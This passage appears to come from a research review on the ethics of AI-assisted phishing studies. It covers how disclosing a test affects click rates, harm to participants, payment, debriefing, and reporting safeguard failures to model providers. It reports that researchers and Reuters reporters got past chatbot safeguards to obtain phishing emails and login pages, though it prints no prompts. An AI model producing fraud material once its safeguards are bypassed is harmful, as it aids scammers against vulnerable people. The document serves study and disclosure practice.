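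Czybik and colleagues also report that personalisation multiplied the click rate by 2.74, although 10.0 divided by 3.9 is about 2.6. The difference arises because the 2.74 figure covers all personalised emails, including the 100 by the senior researcher. According to the detailed results in the appendix, 10.8 percent of those delivered led to a click. The combined rate for generic emails was 3.94 percent, and dividing the unrounded rates gives 2.74. The figure therefore includes human work, although the paper also uses it to describe what an attacker can achieve with AI alone.

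More importantly, this ratio compares different kinds of people. Everyone who received a personalised email had information about them online, while most of those who received a generic one did not. A fairer comparison uses the 600 people with public information who received generic emails. They clicked on 32 of the 547 emails that arrived, or 5.9 percent, against 3.6 percent among people without public information. On this comparison, AI personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8 (95 percent confidence interval roughly 1.2 to 2.5), which is still a real effect but smaller than the headline figure.

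The researchers had also expected people with longer profiles to be easier to fool, but the click rate was 12.7 percent for those with the shortest profiles, 12.1 percent for the middle group and 6.3 percent for those with the longest. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles and lost the telling details. Participants in the study by Francia and colleagues found emails more convincing when the model had more information, but that study varied the amount of information about the same person, while Czybik and colleagues compared different people. The contrast between the two results is therefore not evidence that disclosure distorts results.

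### Knowledge without a choice

A week before the first email, every employee received a notice about the phishing exercise. The notice linked to training material but did not give the exact timing. It told people to delete suspicious messages and not to click on links even if they suspected a test. The emails went out over two weeks, and a debriefing followed one week after the last. The university's administration and its personnel council, which represents the staff, had insisted on both the notice and the debriefing. Czybik and colleagues cite the Dutch experiment as a reason to think the notice reduced clicks, so they treat their figures as a lower bound.

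The employees therefore knew that a test was coming, but the exercise was mandatory and the researchers did not ask for consent. Neither their institute nor the university has an ethics board. The data protection officers of both institutions approved the use of personal data, the security officer and administration reviewed the design, and the personnel council approved the mandatory training.

Czybik and colleagues justify the lack of consent by citing the Menlo Report's principle of beneficence. They argue that the study added very little risk because the university would have sent generic phishing emails anyway, and because someone read every personalised email first and removed four unsuitable ones. This argument is weaker for the employee profiles, because an ordinary exercise would not have involved searching the web for thousands of employees and having a model summarise the results.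 The researchers kept the profiles on secured local servers and promised to delete them after the study.

Employees could not withdraw their data afterwards either. The personnel council required that nobody be able to link a click to a person, so that managers could not punish anyone. The researchers therefore could not tell which result to delete if someone wanted to withdraw. They put anonymity first, but say that other studies should weigh it against the ability to withdraw data again rather than copy their design.

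The study shows that researchers can announce a test and still measure clicks in real inboxes. Because everyone received the announcement, the results can't be used to estimate how many more people would have clicked without it.

### The topic can matter more than the author

The experiment by Bethany and colleagues used GPT-4, so it is now mainly of historical interest as a test of AI, but it still shows how much depends on the choice of email. The university's security team sent the emails as part of its existing monthly phishing exercises, without asking for consent. The emails looked like internal mail from a colleague's hijacked account. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote emails on three topics.

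| Apparent sender and topic | Human author: click rate (share of recipients) | GPT-4: click rate (share of recipients) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's supervisor, professional development | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| University address, glasses for a solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| Unfamiliar colleague, offer of remote work | 4.5% | 4.8% |

Changing the author made at most a modest difference, while changing the sender and topic more than quadrupled the click rate. This also makes the Braunschweig results harder to interpret, because the generic emails there were about a password and a survey, while the personalised ones were mostly about conferences, collaborations and seminars. Some of the difference in clicks may come from the topics rather than the personal details.

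### Why click rates from different studies don't compare

The same clicks can produce very different click rates, so comparing the rate in a study that disclosed its purpose with the rate in one that hid it doesn't measure the effect of concealment.

| Study | Clicks | Divided by | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and Lermen, older volunteers | 12 people clicked | 108 recipients | 11% |
| Same study | 12 people clicked | 268 emails | 4.5% |
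| Bethany and colleagues | 1,052 | 9,129 recipients | 11.5% |
| Same study | 1,052 | 4,591 recipients who opened the email | 22.9% |

The 4.5 percent figure assumes that each of the 12 older people who clicked did so in only one email. A newspaper could truthfully report either that one in nine older people clicked or that fewer than one in twenty emails worked.

Chance has a large effect on click rates in small groups. In Heiding and colleagues' experiment on 101 recruits, 54 percent of a group of about 25 clicked on the automated emails, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 35 to 72 percent. The interval is about 17 to 34 percent for the 99 human-personalised emails that arrived in Braunschweig, and 9.4 to 11.5 percent for the 3,177 AI-personalised ones.

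A larger sample wouldn't remove the differences in setting. Ordinary phishing emails, the control, had a click rate of 12 percent in the experiment with 101 recruits but 19 to 28 percent in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier experiment also led by Heiding. In the Dutch ministry, about 15 percent of the employees who received both fake emails clicked on the first and more than 20 percent on the second, even though they had learned in the meantime that the first was a test. Baillon and colleagues suggest that the second email may have been harder to recognise, or that the later debriefing gave people more time to click. Despite this increase, the comparison with the unprepared group shows that experience makes people less gullible.

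Comparisons between AI and human authors don't transfer easily either. AI matched the human experts among Heiding and colleagues' recruits, but did less than half as well as the human author in Braunschweig. Heiding and colleagues compared leading commercial models with a single human-written email for the whole group, while the Braunschweig study compared smaller local models with a researcher who wrote to each person individually.

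### Which questions need concealment

Researchers need to hide different things depending on what they want to know.

| Question | What participants should not know |
|---|---|
| What share of staff would click, or report the email, on a normal day? | Which message is the test and when it will arrive; ideally, that a test is planned |
| Would people notice without a hint that they are talking to a machine? | That a machine is involved |
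| Does training reduce clicks? | Which messages are tests and when they will arrive |
| Which of two emails is more convincing? | Possibly nothing |
| What made an email look genuine or false? | Nothing |

Even for a normal day, complete secrecy may be unnecessary if the staff already know that their employer runs phishing exercises.

Comparing two emails is the hardest case, because a warning may not lower both click rates by the same proportion. If informed people read more carefully, as the experiment by Parsons and colleagues suggests, they should improve more on emails with visible mistakes than on emails without them. Suppose 12 percent of unwarned people click on a crude email and 54 percent on a polished one, and a warning reduces these rates to 4 and 45 percent. The polished email would then seem about 11 times as effective as the crude one, when it is only 4.5 times as effective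 without a warning. A study that discloses its purpose could therefore exaggerate how much AI improves badly written fraud. Disclosure is probably safer when both emails are polished, or when the goal is only to find out which email is better, not by how much.

Some results from disclosed or artificial settings hold up outside them. In *Lessons From a Real World Evaluation of Anti Phishing Training*, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2008) found that a training method that had worked in the laboratory also worked at a Portuguese company. Hakim and colleagues (2020) developed a laboratory test in which people rate how suspicious emails look. They also examined how these ratings related to the emails' success, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Were you phished?*. Researchers who want to replace a field experiment with a survey should check this relationship for AI-written emails, because ratings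 that predict the success of old mass phishing may not work for messages without obvious mistakes.

### An experiment that would settle it

An organisation that already sends unannounced phishing tests could measure the effect of disclosure without deceiving any additional people. It would assign whole teams at random, as the Dutch ministry did, so that colleagues in different groups are less likely to warn each other. One group would receive no notice. Another would learn that simulated phishing would arrive within the next two months, but could not decline to take part. A third would receive the same notice and could decline.

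Among staff who had no choice about taking part, comparing those given notice with those who weren't would show how knowing about the study changes behaviour. Comparing volunteers with staff who were given notice but no choice would show how much volunteers differ from everyone else. Researchers who compare volunteers with uninformed staff can't separate these two effects.

All groups should receive the same crude and polished emails, alongside comparable genuine ones, to show whether a warning makes people better at spotting fake emails or only more suspicious of all emails. Some teams should receive the emails a day after the notice and others after two or six weeks, to measure how quickly its effect fades. A separate sample of staff could rate the same emails in a survey, to show how closely stated intentions match actual clicks.

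The number of participants a study needs depends on the smallest effect that would matter. With the usual 80 percent power and 5 percent significance level, about 430 people per group would be enough to detect a fall in the click rate from 10 to 5 percent. Detecting a fall from 10 to 8 percent would take about 3,200 per group, and assigning whole teams instead of individuals to groups raises both numbers. A university the size of TU Braunschweig could therefore test on its own whether a notice halves the click rate, but it would need at least one partner to make all three groups large enough to detect the smaller effect.

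## Harm, payment and debriefing of participants

Researchers who hide a study's purpose assume that a simulated attack does participants little harm. A few have asked participants how they felt afterwards, and others have learned this from participants' complaints.

### A test on 108 older volunteers

Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, according to FBI figures that Heiding and Lermen cite. Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters journalists to test whether AI-written emails would deceive older people. The journalists describe the work in *We set out to craft a phishing scam*. They had five chatbots write several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. One reporter also helped recruit and interview participants. Neither side paid the other, and Harvard's ethics board approved the study.

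The volunteers belonged to a large community for older people in southern California and a computer club for seniors in the north of the state. They were unpaid, and they agreed to take part in "a behavioral study on emails" without being told its purpose. Each received one to three emails within a few days. Heiding and Lermen report 268 emails in total, but their counts for the individual models add up to 269. Twelve people clicked, eight of them on emails by Meta AI, three on emails by Grok and one on an email by Claude. The researchers took no money or bank details.

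People who clicked the link saw a page with follow-up questions and an explanation that the link was part of a study. Several later gave interviews. Heiding and Lermen write that several participants appreciated the lesson and felt more alert to phishing.

Neither Heiding and Lermen nor Reuters mentions a debriefing for the other 96 people, so it is unclear what they learned. The researchers may well have sent one. If they didn't, someone who read about an invented charity and meant to look it up later may still believe it exists. These people would also not know that the researchers had recorded whether they clicked, and they would have missed the education that the ethics statement counts in the study's favour. A follow-up email would have been enough to debrief them. In the earlier experiment with 101 recruits, Heiding and colleagues did contact the people who hadn't clicked.

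Working with journalists also affected privacy. Researchers normally hide who clicked, but Reuters named two people who did and published a photograph of one. Both spoke to the reporters, so they presumably agreed to be identified. But the article could help fraudsters choose targets, because it identifies an 85-year-old who clicked on a test email after nearly losing money to a real scam the previous Christmas. Neither account makes clear whether the volunteers knew when they signed up that a news agency was involved.

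### Include vulnerable people or spare them?

The argument for including older people rests on justice, one of the Belmont principles. Researchers who test only students and office workers learn how to protect only those groups, yet older people lose a great deal to fraud. Excluding them "for their own good" also treats competent adults as unable to decide for themselves.

One argument against testing older people is that their vulnerability also makes the test riskier for them. Someone who has just lost savings to a scam, or who worries about a failing memory, may be much more upset about clicking a link in the test than a student would be. The Common Rule requires additional safeguards for people who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, and its examples include people with impaired decision-making but not older people in general. That seems right, since most older people need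 no special protection, but it means researchers have to find out which of their volunteers do. Gressel and colleagues screened people for severe distress before their romance-scam study, but Heiding and Lermen describe no screening.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on what the study can show about older people. The study had no younger participants for comparison, so it can't show that older people are easier to fool. It also probably missed the most vulnerable, because lonely or confused people are less likely to join a computer club. It does show that some older people click on AI-written phishing, but few experts would have doubted that. Including older volunteers was defensible, but a comparison group and a debriefing for everyone would have made the case for it much stronger.

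### The complaints at Indiana University

The best-documented reaction to a phishing study followed an April 2005 experiment at Indiana University, published as *Social Phishing* (2007). Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues used information from social network sites to send students emails that appeared to come from their friends. Of the students who received these emails, 72 percent entered a valid university password on the researchers' website, compared with 16 percent of those who received an email from a stranger. The researchers checked the passwords through the university's login service without storing them. The ethics board had waived the consent requirement, so none of the students had agreed to take part.

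The university's support centre received 30 complaints from a study of 1,731 people, a rate of 1.7 percent. The researchers also counted 28 upset messages and at least 13 positive ones, and seven people asked to be excluded. Some people posting on a blog that the team had set up for anonymous comments called for the researchers to be sacked, expelled or prosecuted.

*Social Phishing* describes most of the 440 blog posts as supportive. But slides by Jagatic and colleagues show that the blog had only 65 posts the day after the debriefing and 327 a day later, when press coverage was bringing in outsiders. When just over 40 comments were online, the Indiana Daily Student's *Students go phishing for user info* (2005) described most of them as furious. Angry people may just post first, but the participants' own reaction was probably worse than the full set of posts suggests.

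A low number of complaints also doesn't mean few people felt embarrassed. Nobody who posted on the blog admitted to being fooled, although hundreds of students had been. Several wrote that they were complaining on behalf of a friend. Someone too ashamed to admit a mistake on an anonymous blog is unlikely to phone the support centre about it.

Of the 1,731 people, 810 never received an attack, but the researchers used their names and addresses as the apparent senders. When puzzled friends contacted them, some thought their computers had a virus and may have changed passwords or installed antivirus software unnecessarily. One told the student newspaper she felt "kind of used". A modern study in which a model mentions real colleagues could cause the same trouble, and researchers who survey only the recipients won't learn about it.

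### Embarrassment, distress, distrust and lost privacy

These harms affect different people and need different remedies. Embarrassment comes from being fooled and often passes. Distress is more serious and can last. People can lose trust even if they spotted the test, and they can lose privacy without finding out.

In *Simulated Stress*, Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2024) measured stress directly. A manufacturer with more than 16,000 employees sent everyone a simulated phishing email without warning. The researchers invited those who clicked and those who reported the email to answer a short questionnaire immediately afterwards.

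| Average answer | Clicked (309 people) | Reported (99 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Stress now, from 1 to 10 | 5.40 | 3.39 |
| Stress on an average working day, from 1 to 10 | 5.50 | 4.81 |
| Confidence in dealing with phishing, from 1 to 5 | 3.56 | 4.10 |

Current stress was two points higher among those who clicked than among those who reported the email, but no higher than on their average working day. Those who reported the email were calmer than usual, perhaps because a pop-up window had just congratulated them. When the researchers asked people to compare their stress with the moment before, those who clicked said it had risen slightly, on average.

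The lower confidence is also hard to interpret. People who were already unsure of themselves may have been more likely to click, and the researchers had no measurements from before the test. A loss of confidence is not always harmful, either. One employee who had been sure of recognising phishing emails learned otherwise, which is useful to know. Another wrote of feeling "worthless within the company", a serious harm that an average would not show.

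Of the 268 employees whose comments on the test the researchers could interpret, 84 percent considered it effective. But only 5.4 percent of those who had clicked or reported the email completed the questionnaire, and people who had ignored the email weren't invited.

Other evidence is also mixed. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020), a research review, cites findings that most employees felt shocked, surprised or even angry at themselves when they learned about a simulated attack. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, most of the 25 employees interviewed felt positive about the tests. But their employer had run such tests for years, and about 175 other people did not accept the invitation to be interviewed.

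Staff trust seems to depend heavily on a phishing test's pretext. The web company GoDaddy tested its staff with an email offering a $650 holiday bonus, and those who opened the link got extra training instead. In *Design phishing tests teaching not tricking*, an article from the American human resources association SHRM, the researcher Ryan Wright says a large field experiment found that phishing tests can evoke "feelings of betrayal". The staff's circumstances matter too. ITPro's *How to patch your security without unravelling the relationship with your staff* includes criticism of a test at a train operator whose staff had kept working after losing a colleague to COVID-19.

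Cruel pretexts are a particular problem for studies of language models. A researcher who asks a model for the most persuasive email possible may well get one about a fake bonus, a dismissal or a sick relative, and the model has no information about which recipients have just been bereaved. Somebody should therefore check every message for cruelty before it goes out, as Czybik and colleagues did when they removed four unsuitable emails. A study that avoids cruel pretexts will underestimate what a criminal willing to use them could achieve, but that is an acceptable limitation.

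The response to a click matters at least as much. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, tested three responses in an experiment. According to its executive summary, a brief training message, compulsory training and a loss of performance pay all made people less susceptible to phishing. But losing pay also made participants more anxious, increased their mental workload and seemed less fair to them. Compulsory training had similar effects, while the brief message did not. Renaud (2021), in *Why companies shouldn't shame employees*, similarly reports that employees whose employers shamed them over a security mistake had a worse relationship with the employer afterwards than those who received support.

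Loss of privacy is easy to overlook because participants may never learn of it. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, the company collected the data and replaced names with codes before passing it to the researchers. This hid employees' identities from the researchers but not from their employer. In the groups that faced consequences for failing, the company also copied each person's manager into the email about the failed test. This was only meant to let managers check that people completed their training, but it also showed them who had failed. Schöps and colleagues arranged for the company in their study to receive only anonymous questionnaire data.

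### What researchers pay

Most ethics boards treat payment as compensation for time. In *To Pay or Not to Pay*, Benbunan-Fich (2023) describes two basic duties towards people recruited online: to pay them at least the equivalent of a minimum hourly wage and to tell them accurately how long the study will take. Researchers' time estimates are often inaccurate, so they may end up paying less than that minimum.

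Two recent studies that recruited through Prolific show how much the estimate matters. Francia and colleagues paid survey participants $5 to rate eight simulated emails. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI*, paid 22 people $2.50 to listen to 16 short scam calls and judge whether each voice was human.

| Study | Payment | Time | Hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francia and colleagues, as planned | $5.00 | 20 minutes | $15.00 |
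| Francia and colleagues, observed median | $5.00 | 30 minutes 33 seconds | $9.82 |
| Bhatti and colleagues, shorter estimate | $2.50 | 8 minutes | $18.75 |
| Bhatti and colleagues, longer estimate | $2.50 | 10 minutes | $15.00 |

Prolific's *Underpaying studies* sets a minimum of $8 an hour and recommends at least $12. The company calculates the rate from participants' median completion time, not the researchers' estimate, and gives researchers 22 days to correct an underpayment. Francia and colleagues met the minimum but paid less than the recommended rate. Half of their participants took longer than the median and so earned even less per hour. Prolific also prompts researchers to pay more if the rate falls below the one they first set. Restoring the planned $15 an hour would have cost another $2.64 per person, or about $475 for all 180.

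Bhatti and colleagues had more room for error. The pay they offered would fall below $12 an hour only if participants took longer than 12.5 minutes, and below $8 only if they took longer than 18 minutes and 45 seconds. But the task took some effort, because participants also had to explain each of their 16 judgements in writing.

It is harder to decide what to pay people who leave early. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, 67 people ran out of time or didn't finish. Paying everyone who opens a survey would invite abuse. But if a participant finds simulated fraud upsetting and loses the whole fee by stopping, the promise that anyone can withdraw without penalty means little. Paying people for the time they spent would be a fair compromise.

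### Can researchers pay too much?

A payment is an undue inducement if it tempts people to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse. Prolific notes that some universities set a maximum hourly rate for this reason. Under Caltech's *Compensation for Research Participants* (2024), a policy for its ethics board, the average local wage is often acceptable, but researchers who pay much less than the average for similar work must justify it. Pay of $10 or $15 an hour is unlikely to be an undue inducement to join a phishing study.

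Hiding a study's purpose also prevents participants from judging whether $5 is enough for being deceived, because they don't know that anyone will deceive them. Neither raising the pay nor eliminating it solves this. The older volunteers in California had no financial inducement, but they also got nothing for their time, while the researchers got a paper and Reuters got a story. The Harvard Psychology Department's *Compensation* lists rates of $10 to $25 an hour for participants in its studies. Reading three emails takes perhaps five minutes, so comparable pay would have been a dollar or two. Withholding such a small amount doesn't make the study exploitative, but a gift card would have been a courtesy.

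Some researchers might want to pay a bonus for spotting fraud, because participants in a laboratory have nothing to lose and the bonus would give them a reason to be careful. But the people who are easiest to deceive would earn the least, and CREST's experiment suggests that they would also feel anxious and badly treated. A bonus also changes the behaviour that the researchers want to measure. Bhatti and colleagues paid everyone the same however well they did. Any bonus should come on top of a full wage, and Prolific advises against using bonuses to reach its minimum pay.

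Students and employees may hesitate to refuse a lecturer or a boss, so who is asking often matters more to them than money. Critics of the Indiana study accused the researchers of exploiting students for the benefit of everyone else. Because the experiment was part of a class project, it also took place near the end of term, when many students were already under stress. In CREST's survey of people who run security training, over 90 percent of organisations used sanctions, so even a harmless research email may look like a threat to someone's job. An employer can reduce this pressure by letting an outside team recruit people, hold the names and keep individual results from managers.

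Rewards don't seem to help much either. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, the company promised some employees a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a phishing email. Those employees reported no more emails than the others, and several interviewees said that reporting was simply part of the job.

### What a debriefing should contain

Participants often misunderstand what happened to them. Many Indiana students believed the researchers had broken into their email accounts, because they didn't know how easily anyone can fake a sender's address. In *Phishing in Organizations*, employees who failed a test saw a training page, and 43 percent of those who remembered it said it made them feel safe. Some may have thought the company had just blocked a real attack. Employees sent to this page became more likely to fall for later tests.

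A good debriefing therefore needs to cover at least the following:

- which messages were fake, including those the person ignored, and that no real attack took place
- who ran the study and why they hid its purpose
- where the researchers found any personal details, what they recorded and who can see it
- whether the person needs to do anything, such as change a password
- how to recognise a similar message in future
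- how to withdraw data, by what date, and whom to contact outside the research team

The debriefing should put the essentials in the first few lines. Most of the employees interviewed for *Content, Nudges and Incentives* had closed the training page without reading it, often because they were busy. The debriefing should also go to everyone the study involved, including people who didn't click and people whose names the researchers used.

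Debriefing people immediately spares them unnecessary worry, but they may warn colleagues who haven't received the email yet. The Indiana team waited three days. Meanwhile, students who had entered their password saw a false message that the server was overloaded, and some came back many times to try again. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, one group didn't learn of its failures until the end of a six-week experiment, because the researchers wanted to measure the effect of telling people. Such a delay may be justified for a harmless link, but not if someone believes that their computer has a virus or their bank account is at risk. A researcher who plans to wait should have a helpline whose staff can reveal the truth to anyone who asks.

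### Does debriefing repair the harm?

In *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research*, Ruohonen, Koskinen and colleagues (2025) note that some authors consider deception acceptable in research, especially when a debriefing follows. A debriefing can correct false beliefs, and it can reduce embarrassment by telling participants that many others clicked too. But it can't give people back the chance to refuse, and their profiles stay in the researchers' files unless the researchers delete them.

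Debriefing can also do harm. Most of the Indiana students who entered a password had no idea that anything was wrong until the researchers told them, and the anger followed the debriefing. But saying nothing would leave participants no better protected against real phishing, deny them any say over their data, and make them angrier still if they found out later. The risk of harm is a good reason to write the debriefing carefully and ask a few people to read a draft.

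Researchers should offer data withdrawal during the debriefing, because participants who weren't told the study's purpose can't make an informed choice before then. The offer needs a deadline, after which the team can destroy the list linking names to results. Employees in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* had 60 days, which seems generous enough. If the data are anonymous from the start, as in the Braunschweig study, researchers have to explain why they can't offer withdrawal.

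If people who clicked withdraw from a study, the click rate can look too low. This has hardly mattered in large studies. Only 14 of 4,554 employees opted out of the company experiment, and the seven people who left the Indiana study were 0.4 percent of the total. Withdrawals can affect a small study more. If six of the 12 older volunteers who clicked had withdrawn, the click rate would have fallen from 11 percent of recipients to 6 percent. Researchers can address this by reporting how many people withdrew, and should still let participants withdraw.

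### Measuring the harm

The main gaps in the existing surveys are that they mostly reach people who are willing to talk and rarely include anyone who didn't receive a test. *Phishing in Organizations* ends by calling for more research on the psychological effects of phishing exercises.

An employer that already runs such exercises could close both gaps without deceiving any more people. It would send the simulated email to randomly chosen teams first and to the others a few weeks later. An independent researcher would ask everyone about stress, confidence and trust in the employer before the first email, the day after it, and a month later, before the remaining teams receive theirs. The questionnaire should look like an ordinary wellbeing survey and not mention phishing, and employees should complete it in paid working time so that more of them respond. About 400 people per group would be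 enough to detect an average difference of half a point on a ten-point stress scale if the standard deviation is 2.5, which is only a guess. More would be needed if whole teams are assigned together.

Averages can't show whether a few people were badly hurt, so the researchers should also count participants who report severe distress and offer them help. They could randomly assign participants to an immediate or a delayed debriefing to find out which helps more. Nobody should send cruel messages just to measure the harm, but researchers could survey staff after an employer has wrongly sent such messages on its own.

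For older people and others at special risk, a smaller study would be a better start. Researchers could tell volunteers exactly what a phishing test involves and ask whether they would agree to one without knowing when it would come. They could then test those who agreed and ask them afterwards whether they would do it again. If many said no, it would be hard to argue that such tests do little harm to that group, even if few people complained.

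## Reporting to model providers and other affected companies

A phishing study can also produce findings that companies need, such as evidence that a provider's model safeguards failed or that an email service's filter let the messages through. Software researchers have a practice called coordinated disclosure for reporting such findings, in which they tell those who can fix a flaw before they tell the public.

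### How it works for software

Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser reports it privately to the browser's maker, with enough detail for the engineers to reproduce it. The maker writes a fix and sends it to users. The finder keeps the details confidential for an agreed period and then publishes them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual period as 90 days. The deadline gives the maker time to fix the flaw but prevents it from suppressing the report.

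AI companies use the same routine when they find flaws in other people's software. OpenAI introduced a policy for this after its AI systems found previously unknown flaws in outside products. Under the policy, OpenAI may publish a flaw if the maker is unlikely to act or has not acted diligently after being told about it, or if publication is essential to protect the public.

This routine suits software because a flaw is usually in particular code, one company or project maintains that code, and the attack stops working once users install the fix. Keeping the flaw secret for a short time therefore protects people. These conditions often don't hold for a model that writes persuasive scams.

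### Is there a fault to fix?

Dave Willner, who used to lead OpenAI's trust and safety team, told Reuters that chatbots generally handle a request in three steps. Filters examine the request, a model trained to refuse harmful requests responds to it, and more filters examine the response. A failure at one of these steps can be specific enough to report. For example, if a filter stops blocking fake bank alerts after an update, the provider can reproduce the problem, repair the filter and test it again.

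The ability to write a warm, clear and convincing email is different, because customers pay for it. Heiding and Lermen point out that malicious and legitimate messages can be identical in form. A student who has lost a wallet abroad and a fraudster may both want the same message asking a grandmother for money, so no provider can remove the ability to write it for only one of them.

The PHISHGEN study of AI-generated login pages shows why it can be odd to report a capability as a flaw. Ji and colleagues found that pages most often failed because their code did not save what visitors typed, which explained 7,061 of 17,232 failures. They expect providers to benefit from this analysis, but correcting the mistake would make a provider's model better at building websites, including phishing pages whenever its safeguards failed.

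Providers can still try to recognise fraudulent requests, but fraud is rare among the requests they receive. In 2023, researchers trained a program to detect requests for phishing emails. In a test with equal numbers of fraudulent and honest requests, it caught 93 percent of the fraudulent ones, and 95 percent of the requests it flagged were fraudulent, so it must also have flagged about 5 percent of the honest ones. If one email request in 1,000 were fraudulent, the program would flag about 50 honest requests for every fraudulent one it caught. Current filters are probably better, but a provider that wants to block requests automatically still needs a very low rate of false alarms.

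### Many models and many copies

Longpre and Appel (2025) explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one AI system is often "transferable", meaning that similar systems have it too. A browser flaw, by contrast, usually affects only one company's product. If researchers tell only one AI provider, the others are exposed when they publish, but each additional company they tell makes the flaw harder to keep secret. Fixes may transfer too. The 2023 team trained another detector on ChatGPT-written requests for phishing websites, and it was 93 percent accurate on requests written by Claude and 95 percent on those written by Google's Bard.

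Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A provider can improve the next version, but the old copies will keep working. Ji and colleagues ran ten of their 14 models from downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Four of the ten were "uncensored" models, which lack the usual restrictions on harmful content, so their makers would learn nothing new from a report that the models write phishing pages.

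Even so, repairing commercial models' safeguards is worthwhile. The uncensored models rarely produced working pages more than 45 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, did so about 90 percent of the time. A criminal who had to switch to an uncensored model would get worse pages, at least until the downloadable models caught up.

It is also hard to tell whether a fix has worked, because a model may refuse a request in one chat and fulfil it in the next. Reuters saw this happen within minutes. Longpre and Appel therefore recommend that reports state how often the bad output appears. A model that refuses a request ten times in a row after a fix could still be fulfilling about 26 percent of such requests (the upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval). After 40 straight refusals, the limit is about 7 percent, which may still be enough for a fraudster who can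 ask again.

Researchers should report a specific safeguard failure to the provider privately and set a deadline. If they have found only that a model writes convincingly, waiting 90 days achieves little because no fix will come. In that case, they can send the provider their results, warn those who can defend against the messages, and decide separately what to release.

### Who told the providers, and what they answered

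The 2023 team closely followed the usual routine for reporting software flaws. It had used ChatGPT, Bard and Claude to produce phishing material, and it reported its findings to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The report included the steps to reproduce the attacks, the prompts, and a link to the team's detector, which the companies could have used as a defence. Google accepted the report and rated it at the highest severity for a fix. The team planned to publish the ChatGPT prompts after OpenAI's 90-day period and the Bard prompts after Google confirmed a repair. In its published account, the team does not give OpenAI's or Anthropic's response or report whether any repair worked.

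In 2025, Reuters asked the companies behind six chatbots about its reporters' tests. The reporters had got past the safeguards of all six.

| Company | Reply |
|---|---|
| Google | Said it had retrained Gemini and added safeguards, but declined to detail the changes |
| Meta | Called the problem industry-wide and said it invests in safeguards and tests them |
| Anthropic | Said phishing violates its policy and that it may suspend or ban users |
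| OpenAI | Declined to comment on the test results, but said it works to disrupt scams |
| xAI | Did not respond |
| DeepSeek | Did not respond |

Only Google reported a change in response to the tests, saying it had retrained Gemini. Gemini was not among the five chatbots whose emails went to the older volunteers, so they had not clicked on any of its emails. Most of the clicks had come from Meta AI's emails, but Meta announced no specific fix. Other companies may have made changes without saying so. Reuters was also asking for comment on a news story rather than agreeing with the companies on a period for fixes.

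Telling a provider once may not be enough. OpenAI wrote in a March 2023 technical report that GPT-4 was useful for drafting phishing emails and that the company had trained its models to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests. When GPT-5 came out in 2025, Reuters had little trouble getting phishing emails from it. Aviv Ovadya, who had helped test GPT-4 in 2022, told the reporters it was "frustrating that we couldn't have done more". The episode suggests that researchers should repeat their tests on each new model.

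Recent papers contain little about advance notice:

- Heiding and Lermen do not mention reporting their results to the six providers themselves, though their partners at Reuters contacted all of them. They recommend that governments consider requiring AI companies to monitor for misuse and making them liable for losses caused by inadequate safeguards.
- Ji and colleagues list providers among the stakeholders and expect them to benefit "following publication". Their ethics section mentions no earlier notice.
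- Francia and colleagues also count the companies whose services they used as stakeholders, but they discuss OpenAI only as a company that processed participants' data.

The survey by Francia and colleagues may not have revealed a safeguard failure, since a provider might want its model to write simulated phishing for research and training. Ji and colleagues have less excuse for not reporting, because they deliberately got past safeguards and could have told each commercial provider which ones had failed. But they were not breaking an established norm, since Longpre and colleagues found that researchers differed widely in their impressions of whether and when to notify companies before publishing.

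### Banks, email services and other vendors

Other affected companies can't fix the model, but they may be able to block the messages it generates or warn their customers. Whether they can use a finding depends on how specific it is.

Imitated brands probably learn little from a report of one more fake email. BMO, a North American bank, told Reuters that it blocks 150,000 to 200,000 phishing emails to its employees every month. Reuters also asked two institutions that chatbots had imitated for comment. JPMorgan Chase said it was investing billions in protecting customers and wanted technology companies to make similar commitments, and the US Internal Revenue Service declined to comment.

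A pattern across many fakes is more useful. Ji and colleagues found the brand's name in the text of 84 percent of AI-generated pages, but a recognisable logo on only 18 percent. For criminals' phishing kits, the figures were 91 and 42 percent. Detectors that rely on logos will therefore miss many AI-generated pages. Ji and colleagues suggest looking for a brand's name next to a login or payment form. The makers of email filters and web browsers could try this before the paper comes out.

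Email services sometimes have faults that are well suited to the usual process for reporting software vulnerabilities. Heiding and Lermen cite a case in which hidden text in an email caused Gmail to show a false security warning. It is less clear how that process applies to the university's filters at TU Braunschweig, which let almost every simulated attack through. The filter's maker would want to know about the failure, but could not fix it by blocking every polite invitation to a conference.

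Researchers running a field experiment also have to decide whether to warn companies before sending any messages. An email service that knows about the test may block the messages, which would spoil the results. Researchers can avoid this by working with an employer that controls its own mail system, as the Braunschweig team did. They should tell the firm that hosts the page the messages link to about the study in advance, because a recipient may report the page as fraud. The firm could then take the page down during the experiment or spend time investigating a harmless site.

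Some teams build target profiles from public data on social networks and other platforms. If a team's tool copied thousands of profiles despite a platform's limits on automated collection, the team has found a specific weakness and should report it to the platform. If the profiles simply drew on posts that users chose to make public, the platform has no fault to repair.

Reporting to every affected company is a lot to ask of a small research team. Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive one standard report and forward it to the right recipients, including developers, data providers, hosting services and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the publication date and handle requests for more time. A centre handling phishing research would need to add banks and imitated brands, which are not on their list.

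### Banned accounts and stored data

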